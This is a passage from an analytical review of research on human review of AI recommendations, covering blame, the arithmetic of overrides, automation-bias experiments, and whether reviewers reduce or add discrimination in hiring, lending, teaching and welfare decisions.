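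That could mean having a veto is enough to make people feel responsible. But all participants had learned in training that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome, so they may simply have repeated this. The experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of having the power to overrule. Real employers often tell reviewers the same thing.

Participants gave the human expert a responsibility score of 4.39, the AI's seller 3.81, its programmer 3.69, and the AI itself 2.64. At least when asked specifically about the programmer and seller, participants held them partly responsible too, rather than assigning all the responsibility they withheld from the AI to the person using it.

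Feeling responsible might make reviewers more careful, but it might also make them less willing to use a system. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite research in which the more responsible people felt for an algorithm's results, the less likely they were to use it.

People with an official oversight role may also lose their sense of influence over time. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour, but the assistant was updated with this feedback only once. The tutors disliked not knowing whether their work made any difference, and a redesigned interface did not solve the problem. The study did not measure blame, and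 little was at stake compared with surgery.

### Is it fair to blame a reviewer who had no real control?

Blame normally requires some control. A reviewer who has ten seconds for each case and sees only the recommendation can't reasonably be expected to find an error that would take an hour to uncover. Blaming the reviewer for missing it is unfair and distracts attention from whoever decided that ten seconds was enough.

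One reply is that formal authority carries a duty to check, because other people rely on a reviewer's approval. A patient takes a doctor's signature to mean that the doctor has considered the case, so a doctor who signs without looking misleads the patient, even if the recommendation was correct. Reviewers may not know which recommendations are wrong, but they usually know whether they are checking them. If they can't check, they should refuse to approve the cases or tell someone that the review isn't working.

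This is a good reason to blame a reviewer who had the time and information to check but did not. It is less convincing when nobody in the job could have checked properly. A reviewer in that position may deserve blame for keeping quiet about the problem, but not for missing the error. That blame should be light if managers already knew about the problem, or if the reviewer would probably have lost their job for complaining.

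The reviewer's duty does not reduce the organisation's. Routine approval is only nominal oversight, so an organisation can't use it as evidence that it took care, even if the reviewer was careless. The public may still blame the organisation less when there is a reviewer. In the car experiments, people blamed the machine and its maker less when a human had also failed to act. If the same is true when supervisors never had a real chance to act, a company could avoid some of the blame for an accident by adding such a supervisor, without making the accident any less likely.

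## Do people overrule the recommendations that are wrong?

People usually overrule wrong recommendations more often than right ones, but when the system is better at the task than they are, their overrides often don't improve the decisions overall. A jury sees only one override that went badly, which isn't enough to judge whether a reviewer does more good than harm. That requires counting both the mistakes the reviewer corrected and the right recommendations they overruled.

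### The arithmetic of overruling

Take a yes/no decision, such as whether to investigate a family. Let e be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, h the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrules, and f the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrules. With only two options, overruling a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision, and overruling a right one always produces a mistake. So:

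final error = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the mistakes the reviewer lets through, and the second is the mistakes the reviewer adds.

Suppose a reviewer overrules 50% of wrong recommendations and only 4% of right ones, which looks like good judgment. The table shows the results over 1,000 decisions with a weak system and a strong one.

| | System wrong 10% of the time | System wrong 2% of the time |
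|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Mistakes the reviewer corrects | 50 | 10 |
| Mistakes the reviewer adds | 36 | 39 |
| Final mistakes | 86 | 49 |

The same reviewer cuts the weak system's error rate from 10% to 8.6% but raises the strong system's from 2% to 4.9%, because the strong system makes few mistakes to correct and many right recommendations that can be wrongly overruled. This reviewer has no net effect on accuracy when the system is wrong f/(f + h) of the time, or about 7.4%. Overruling improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

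If a system is right more than half the time, someone who overrules it at random (so that h equals f) will make it worse. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) assumes that users are no more likely to accept good advice than bad, and concludes that a decision aid may be most useful if it makes the decision itself. Later experiments show that this assumption is too pessimistic, but it is a useful baseline.

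The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. With the strong system, the reviewer adds about four mistakes for every one corrected, which could still be worthwhile if the corrected mistakes were more than four times as serious. A hotline might accept several unnecessary investigations to avoid missing one child in danger. The example also assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way with both systems, but people may check less carefully if a system is rarely wrong.

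### How well do people choose what to overrule?

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing over 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it wrongly contradicted someone's first answer, people kept their own answer 80% of the time. But when it rightly contradicted them, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time.

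The 80% success rate at resisting bad advice leaves out cases in which the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to object. We can estimate h and f from the published averages. Out of 100 cases, the AI was wrong in about 23. People disagreed with it in 13 of those and held firm in about 10, so they overruled roughly 45% of its wrong recommendations (h). The AI was right in the other 77. People disagreed in 21 of those and stuck to their own wrong answer in about 14, so they overruled roughly 18% of its right recommendations (f). Their final error rate was about 26%, compared with 23% for the AI alone and 31% for people alone.

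Berger and colleagues attribute this result to two weaknesses. People were not good enough at telling right advice from wrong, and they were too reluctant to take advice of either kind. The second would be easier to fix, since people would only need to defer more often. But unless they got better at spotting errors, they would also accept more of the AI's mistakes.

The same pattern appears in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a much broader analysis of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23), where g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving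 the AI's input, so this is mostly evidence about people who could overrule a recommendation.

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Because the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference must have come from which recommendations people overruled. People who are good at classifying birds are presumably also better at noticing when the AI has misclassified one.

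This is evidence against using human review to improve systems that already outperform the reviewers. But the results varied widely between experiments, and the studies may not represent how people use AI at work. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found none in the comparison with the better of people or AI alone.

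Another objection is that most participants had no chance to learn when the AI was unreliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Human–AI combinations tended to do better with this feedback, especially when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, they clearly did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though the range of plausible values included zero. None of the studies randomly varied feedback, so it may not have caused the difference. Many real reviewers also get little feedback; a caseworker who closes a case,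 for example, may never learn what happened to the child.

### When the reviewer knows only what the model knows

In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova measured how the power to override affected both uptake and accuracy in the same experiment. Their 292 participants, mostly students at the Swiss technical university ETH Zurich, predicted American students' maths scores using the same task and model as the original adjustable-model experiments. For each block of five students, they chose whether to receive estimates from the model or from another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had selected human estimates that were all within 2 percentiles of the model's.

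In one group, the chosen estimate automatically became the participant's prediction. In the other, participants saw it already filled in and could change it as much as they liked. They earned up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction, but did not find out during the task how well they were doing.

| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm over a person | 66% | 73% |
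| Confidence in own predictions (0–100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error (percentiles) | 17.4 | 18.0 |

People who could adjust the estimates were more confident in their predictions, though these were slightly less accurate. The difference was 0.6 percentiles and just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). People changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't simply accepting them. When they made a change, they moved the model's estimates less than they moved nearly identical estimates from another person.

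Participants were also slightly less likely to adjust the worst estimates. They adjusted 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the rest. When they did adjust, they changed the worst estimates by less (9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail to act as an "emergency brake".

The experiment does not support a conclusion this strong. The power to overrule a model is useful only if people can recognise its errors. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject and their family's socio-economic status, and the model used only those same facts. Its largest errors were for students who did far better or worse than such facts would suggest. If a student with an unpromising profile came near the top of the country, a reviewer would have seen nothing to suggest that the model's low estimate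 was wrong, and even a perfectly rational reviewer would have left it alone.

The small difference between 60% and 64% is also weaker evidence than it seems. Every participant saw the same 20 students, and the large errors were the worst quarter, so the comparison is between about 5 students and 15 others. Participants were less likely to change very high or very low estimates, which could explain the gap if a few of those five students had such estimates. The result is consistent with participants being unable to tell large errors from small ones, which is less alarming than people avoiding correcting the worst mistakes.

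Most people in one study did not treat a surprising recommendation as a warning that something had gone wrong. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, then showed them a computer's estimate and let them revise their own. Some participants gave less weight to recommendations far from their own estimates and some gave more, but the most common approach was to compromise by about the same fraction regardless of distance. A reviewer with the same information as the model may not find its worst errors surprising anyway, because the reviewer would probably have made similar ones.

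Always compromising between one's own judgment and the recommendation is a poor way to use override, because it loses some of the benefit of good recommendations and corrects only part of the error in bad ones. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied on an algorithm too much when their own insights were more valuable and too little when those insights were less valuable.

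### Errors that people could have seen

Reviewers catch more wrong recommendations when the evidence in front of them contains the answer, though they still accept some in cases they would have judged correctly alone. In the first experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked 169 psychology students to classify images of fictitious tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. Half of the students also saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI. It was right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for all ten in which one particular colour made up 60% of the cells.

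The students only had to look at the picture to see that the label was wrong. Those without the AI misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten images, and those with it misclassified 2.21. So the students overruled most of the bad recommendations, but the AI still tripled their errors on these images. The students who made the most errors tended to think the AI was more accurate and helpful. Trust may have led them to stop checking, or they may have rated the AI more highly because they hadn't noticed its mistakes.

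People find it harder to reject wrong recommendations when they have to interpret the evidence. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the system some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

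By a rough calculation, the inexperienced radiologists got about 38% of the last 40 mammograms wrong, although they would have got only 30% wrong by following every suggestion. They accepted most of the bad suggestions and rejected a fair number of good ones. The very experienced radiologists got about 29% wrong, only slightly better than if they had followed every suggestion, because they also rejected good ones. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would be unusually bad, and with a better one the experienced radiologists would have done worse than the AI alone.

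People may also struggle when they most need to be sceptical. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) separately analysed 122 low-confidence items, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could easily have been due to chance.

In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) summarises a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then reduced its reliability in stages from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last stage, they also mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

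Neely presents this as a failure of oversight, and in one important way it was. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Physicians who don't notice that a system has broken won't report it or switch it off, so each later patient depends on their own physician to catch its errors.

The accuracy figures are less worrying. If a reliability of 0% means that every recommendation in the last stage was wrong, the physicians, who were right 58% of the time, must have rejected at least 58% of the recommendations. They may have managed this by judging each heart sound for themselves, without ever concluding that the AI was faulty. The summary does not include how accurate they would have been with the same mismatched cues and no AI, so we cannot tell how much the AI misled them.

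In the first stage, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians only 81%, so they would have done better by always following it. Given their 19% error rate, they must have overruled between about 10% and 21% of its right answers, depending on how many of its wrong ones they caught. The same reviewers reduced the accuracy of a good system but greatly improved on a broken one, as expected from the arithmetic.

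Having some of the physicians form their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer, an often-proposed cure for automation bias, did not help overall. In the final stage, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This is surprising because committing to an answer first should make a physician harder to mislead. The mismatched cues may have confused their first judgments too, but that would not obviously explain why they did worse than the others. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 48 physicians were divided between the groups.

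This result is a good reason to consider acceptability and accuracy separately. In the German eye-doctor experiment, an AI's suggested diagnosis did not lower patients' trust if the doctor had examined the images before looking at the suggestion. The same sequence might reassure patients in a heart clinic even if it did not improve the diagnosis.

The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the system failed far more abruptly than most systems would. A gradual decline might be even harder to notice, though it would do less damage each day.

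Law students reviewing court documents did considerably better. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an AI system to check whether debt-collection cases in Los Angeles met seven legal requirements. In each case, a company that had bought a debt asked to win automatically because the debtor had not responded. The system gave a recommendation on each requirement, with links to the relevant passages in the case file. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then had each review 12 cases with or without the system.

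The students using the system caught most of its mistakes. They were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the unaided students, and slightly more accurate than the system alone on six of the seven requirements. For example, unaided students correctly judged whether the file supported the debtor's address in 85% of cases, the system in 89%, and students using the system in 92%. The advantage over the system alone was at most about three points, and the researchers did not show that it was statistically significant. On the seventh requirement, the system alone was more accurate than the students using it.

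These students had the same documents as the AI and could click on a citation to see whether it supported the recommendation. They could check a debtor's address, for example, because it was in the file. The participants in the test-score experiment also had the same facts as the model, but they couldn't check its predictions this way because the profile didn't include the teenager's future test score. The students had up to ten minutes for each case, compared with an average of about four for the court's own attorneys, so the court might not get the same results.

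### When the reviewer has other information

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had the caller's account, which the score left out, and could check the county's records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a technical fault that made the tool treat some facts about a family as absent. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one displayed. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

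Staff were good at finding families whose risk the tool had underestimated. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported these choices. When the displayed score was too low, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families investigated, compared with 15% for other families with similar displayed scores.

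Some families' correct scores were high enough for the "mandatory screen-in" label. Staff were about as likely to investigate these families when the displayed score was far too low, by more than 12 points, as when the label appeared.

Staff were not as good at spotting false alarms. They overruled the mandatory label and didn't investigate in 43% of the calls that displayed it by mistake, compared with 34% of all the calls that displayed it. This difference is in the right direction but much smaller than the one for underestimated scores, though overruling a label required a supervisor's approval. Not every override of a correct label was a mistake, because staff had to consider more than the score.

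De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff succeeded mainly because they had access to the calls and the original records. Staff had also learned the job before the tool existed, and people hired later might not read the records as well. The researchers suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had shown the facts behind each score, which implies that staff had been correcting for the fault without knowing about it. Like the physicians, they could disagree with individual recommendations without realising that the system was broken.

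The study is strong evidence that experienced staff can resist bad scores in real cases, but it does not show that their overrides improved decisions overall. For that, we would need to know what would have happened if the county had always followed the score, including for the families that staff decided not to investigate. The researchers also compared staff decisions with the corrected score, which is only a prediction.

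*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a theoretical model that helps explain why the source of a reviewer's information matters. When a person and an AI draw on mostly different evidence, even an imperfect person benefits from seeing the AI's recommendation. When their evidence overlaps more, people may count the same evidence twice. A doctor might see a worrying test result, receive a recommendation based on that same result, and treat the recommendation as independent confirmation. In the model, a weak AI can then make the person's decisions worse than they would be without AI. The model also predicts that if the AI keeps improving, it will eventually do better alone than with a person in both situations, because people continue to combine the evidence badly.

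### Uptake and accuracy

Letting people overrule a good model can improve accuracy by making them more willing to use it, but can reduce accuracy if their changes make its recommendations worse. The net effect depends on what people would do if they couldn't overrule it.

Sele and Chugunova found that the power to adjust raised uptake and lowered accuracy, but their experiment could not show whether the benefit of higher uptake can outweigh the harm from adjustments. Participants chose between two equally accurate sources, so choosing the algorithm more often could not improve their predictions, and only the harm could show up in the results. In the original adjustable-model experiments, the power to adjust could help by stopping people from relying on their own, much worse judgment.

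Together, figures from these experiments give a rough idea of the trade-off. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the power to adjust the model raised uptake from 32% to 76%, and people were off by 18.2 percentiles with the model alone and 24.5 without it. Sele and Chugunova found that adjustments added 0.6 percentiles to the model's error.

| | No power to adjust | Power to adjust |
|---|---|---|
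| People may refuse the model | 22.5 | 20.2 |
| Everyone uses the model | 18.2 | 18.8 |

Letting people adjust the model reduces the average error by 2.3 percentiles if they are free to refuse the model, but increases it by 0.6 if everyone would use the model anyway. The power to adjust would therefore offset the error it adds even if it raised uptake only from about 69% to 76%. These figures are rough because they come from different groups of people, and those who refused the model may have been unusual. But the bicycle experiment fits the same pattern, since the power to adjust reduced people's errors without making them as accurate as the model alone.

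An organisation needs to know whether its staff would follow a model they could not overrule. Managers can order them to, but staff who dislike the order may get around it, for example by changing the information they enter. If staff would comply, letting them overrule the model is justified only by the mistakes they correct. But if they would otherwise ignore the model, it may be worth letting them adjust its recommendations even though some of the adjustments do harm.

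Letting people overrule a system might also be worthwhile as protection against a breakdown, but it can add errors while the system is working normally. The reviewer described earlier overrules half of wrong recommendations and 4% of right ones. With a system that is normally wrong 2% of the time, this reviewer adds 2.9 percentage points to the error rate. If a fault makes the system wrong half the time, the reviewer cuts the error rate from 50% to 27%. The system would have to be broken more than about 11% of the time for the reviewer to do more good than harm overall, assuming all mistakes are equally serious and nobody switches the system off. A reviewer who caught just as many wrong recommendations but overruled only 0.4% of right ones would reduce the error rate from 2% to 1.4% even while the system was working normally.

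## Does human review stop discriminatory recommendations?

Human review can weaken the effect of a discriminatory recommendation, but in experiments it seldom removes the bias, and reviewers sometimes add their own. Reducing the total number of mistakes doesn't necessarily make decisions less discriminatory, because discrimination depends on who suffers the mistakes. If a system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified women and 4% of qualified men, a reviewer who corrects half of each group's mistakes leaves 5% and 2%, so qualified women are still two and a half times as likely to be wrongly rejected.

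Lawmakers often expect human review to protect people from discrimination. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. To judge whether oversight achieves this, we need to compare reviewers' decisions with those the system would have made alone and those people would have made without the system.

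### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested human review in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, split about evenly between two countries. The researchers first asked 528 other people to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple in value and chose how much to repay. The professionals then chose one "applicant" from each of 12 pairs of these people, either to hire for the adding task or to lend to. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

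About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Even when the AI preferred one applicant by the widest margin, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they rated the two AIs as equally fair.

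Participants without an AI slightly favoured women. A woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. This advantage disappeared with the fair AI. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that the generic AI turned the advantage into a bias against women. The detailed analysis in the longer report finds this reversal mainly among male participants, so it is safer to conclude that the generic AI shifted choices towards men than that it made the whole group biased against women.

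The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality. German participants kept favouring German applicants over Italian ones, although the AI ignored nationality. The generic AI increased bias against Italians, most of all among Italian participants, who had shown none when they decided alone.

The screen showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so participants could see that the generic AI graded women lower because of their gender. They seem to have partly discounted the gender grades, which had only a marginal influence on their choices. The nationality grades had a clearer influence. Perhaps people are more alert to sexism than to prejudice between Germans and Italians, though the experiment did not test this.

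Before seeing any applicants, participants stated which types they preferred. These preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with none. This is mildly reassuring, because a fair AI could in theory help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely by giving them an accurate starting point to adjust. But it also means that the fair AI did not reduce the influence of people's preferences.

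Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. This is true in that the AI still shifted people's choices, but their main comparison is with people who had no AI. The case for having a reviewer depends more on what the AI would have done alone. Gender counted as much as any other characteristic in the generic AI's grades, so the AI would probably have picked the man in most mixed pairs. Participants mostly ignored the AI, so they must have blocked a lot of its discrimination.

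Recruiters also rejected most of the AI's useful advice. Those using either AI hired people who had solved 59.9 sums on average, compared with 59.1 for recruiters without one. Always following the generic AI would have raised the average to 64.8, and always following the fair one would have raised it to 61.2. These two figures may overstate the AIs' performance, because the researchers did not test the AIs on a separate set of applicants.

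An employer who cared only about sums would prefer the generic AI, and some reviewers might go along. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals generally put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. The interviews can't explain the choices in the experiment, where nobody had an employer to please, but real recruiters and loan officers do.

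### Overruling what looks unfair

Reviewers might do better if they could see why a system made its recommendation. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this by asking 600 online participants whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Recruiting tools classify people in a similar way to select who sees a vacancy, so a tool that misclassifies a woman professor as a teacher may never show her a suitable job.

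An AI recommended an answer for each biography. The researchers chose biographies on which it made stereotyped mistakes, taking women professors for teachers and men teachers for professors. One group of participants saw only the recommendations. Their mistakes followed the same pattern as the AI's, but much less strongly:

| Mistake | AI alone | Participants without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Woman professor called a teacher | 3 of 4 | 41.3% |
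| Man professor called a teacher | 0 of 3 | 21.9% |
| Woman teacher called a professor | 0 of 3 | 39.9% |
| Man teacher called a professor | 3 of 4 | 58.9% |

Review therefore made the treatment of men and women more equal, but this doesn't show that the reviewers were good at spotting biased recommendations, because more random mistakes can also narrow a gap between groups. The reviewers were right only about 59% of the time. Someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have been right half the time and would have removed the gender gap completely.

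The other two groups also saw highlighted words that had supposedly led to each recommendation. One group saw words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". The other saw words associated with gender, including "she" and "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". The highlighting came from two real models with different vocabularies. The researchers picked biographies for which both models made the same recommendation, so the two groups saw identical recommendations with different apparent reasons.

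In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga found that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when its explanation highlighted words about gender. They tended to overrule it against the stereotype, labeling more women as professors and more men as teachers. Without explanations, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they did male professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

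Neither kind of highlighting made people more accurate. Average accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 58.0% with gendered words highlighted and 56.9% with job-related words highlighted, and these differences could easily be due to chance. When highlighted gendered words made people suspicious, those people became more likely to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one. They corrected more of the AI's mistakes about women but also overruled more correct recommendations.

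If reviewers can't reduce the number of mistakes, it may still be better for the mistakes to fall more equally on men and women. But overrides only achieve this if the AI is biased in the direction reviewers suspect. If the AI had made as many mistakes about men as about women, the same overrides would have created a gap.

Participants rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5 when they saw gendered words and 3.53 when they saw job-related ones. Those who gave the lowest ratings overruled 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. In the group that saw gendered words, the ratio of good overrides to bad ones stayed about the same however fair people thought the AI was. People answered the fairness questions after the task, so overruling the AI a lot may have lowered their opinion of it.

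The AI that seemed fairer was exactly as biased as the other on these 14 biographies. A model can make stereotyped mistakes without using any words about gender, because other words are more common in men's or women's biographies. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by designing explanations that hide a system's use of sensitive information. Reviewers would then think better of the system and overrule it less. They would be responding to how the decision looks, as members of the public do when they judge a procedure fairer because it involves a human.

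### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer can also discriminate by choosing which recommendations to accept. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, call one form of this "selective adherence", in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. It depends on whom the advice is about, unlike automation bias.

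In three survey experiments in the Netherlands, participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance, supposedly with 95% accuracy. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which evidence to believe.

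In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, only 11.5% of those who saw an algorithm's scores dismissed the teacher with the lowest one, compared with 11.9% of those who saw consultants' scores. There was therefore no sign that people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. Most participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

In the second experiment, with 904 people, some participants saw a typical Dutch name for the lowest-scoring teacher and others saw "El Amrani", a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Participants of Dutch descent were more likely to follow the score and dismiss the teacher when she had the Moroccan name. Whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants made no significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected an algorithm to worsen the discrimination by making prejudice seem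 objective, but they found no evidence of this.

The result may have little to do with advice, because only the teacher with the lowest score had the Moroccan name. Participants may have been more willing to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score. Researchers could separate the two explanations by also giving the name to a teacher with a high score. If people then overruled the high score more often, they would be using the advice selectively whether the score was high or low. Either explanation counts against human review, since the written evidence favoured the teacher and her name made people less willing to act on it.

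The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk, and officials' decisions discriminated against minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination.

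That explanation is plausible, but there was no survey of civil servants before the scandal to compare with. They may always have differed from the general public, or they may have guessed why one teacher had a Moroccan name and answered carefully. The researchers note that such surveys often fail to detect discrimination because participants want to look good. If awareness was the cause, we don't know how long it will last once the scandal leaves the news.

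Evidence from American courts suggests that selective adherence occurs in real decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's study of Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory in pre-trial decisions in 2011. Judges were more likely to overrule a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant. Judges know things about a case that the score leaves out, so some of this difference could have other causes. But Green and Chen found a similar pattern in experiments where members of the public predicted reoffending. Participants followed the algorithm more when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one.

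### Harsh marks from a machine

Reviewers may also correct an overly harsh decision less fully when they think a machine made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work that had already been marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, while others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had.

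The teachers then gave their own marks. The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", their term for the distance between a teacher's mark and the correct one. If the work deserved 8 and a teacher gave it 6, the gap was 2. The term does not refer to a gap between groups of students.

When the original mark was too harsh, the average gap was about 1.4 points among teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark and 1.6 among those who thought an AI had. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, such as subject, county and usual leniency, the AI label increased the gap by an estimated 0.3 points, or 22%. Without the adjustment, the increase was about 14%. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

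The label mattered less than the teachers' general reluctance to correct the mark fully. The original mark was 3 points too low, and teachers could easily work out the correct mark from the list of right and wrong answers. Yet even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, their marks were about 1.4 points off on average.

Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers left harsh AI marks in place because they saw strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the marker's ability only after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. They also rated human markers as more able than the AI in both the harsh and lenient cases, which makes it hard to explain the result by greater faith in the AI's ability.

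The experiment suggests how discrimination could survive review, although it did not test this directly because it did not vary the student's gender or background. If an automated marker were too harsh on pupils writing in their second language, for example, teachers might correct less of the unfairness than they would if a colleague had done the marking.

Some of the teachers thought an AI would be unfair for a different reason, because it couldn't take into account circumstances such as a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or abuse at home. One asked how to mark a child from Egypt who would have to marry at 12 if held back a year. Most people would want a teacher to have some discretion to raise the mark in such a case. But teachers could also use that discretion to favour certain pupils, and they may give the benefit of the doubt to those they find easiest to sympathise with.

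### When review reduces bias

Reviewers are most likely to reduce bias when they can see individual mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment on a classification task like the one Vicente and Matute used, in which people could check the AI's answer by looking at the picture. People who were warned that the AI could be wrong adopted less of its bias, and 93% of them noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned.

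The professionals in Italy and Germany also had a warning, but it was much harder to act on because it didn't show which people the AI had judged wrongly. They could see that the generic AI had marked a woman down for her gender, but not whether she would have solved more sums than the man she was compared with. Similarly, people who saw gendered words highlighted in a biography had reason to distrust the AI in general, but the highlighting didn't show which women were professors.

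Even a reviewer who makes only correct overrides can introduce discrimination. Suppose a fair system assesses 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women and wrongly rejects 100 of each. A reviewer then overturns 60 of the men's rejections but only 30 of the women's, perhaps because the men's careers look more familiar. Mistakes fall from 200 to 110, but the wrongful rejection rate, which was 10% for both groups, is now 4% for men and 7% for women.

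An auditor who checked the reviewer's 90 overrides one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. The discrimination is in the unfavourable recommendations that the reviewer accepted, which affected 70 women but only 40 men. To find it, an organisation has to record which recommendations reviewers accept as well as which they overrule, and compare the final results for each group. Testing the AI for bias before use would not reveal the problem, because the AI in this example is unbiased.

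## How often do people overrule recommendations at work?

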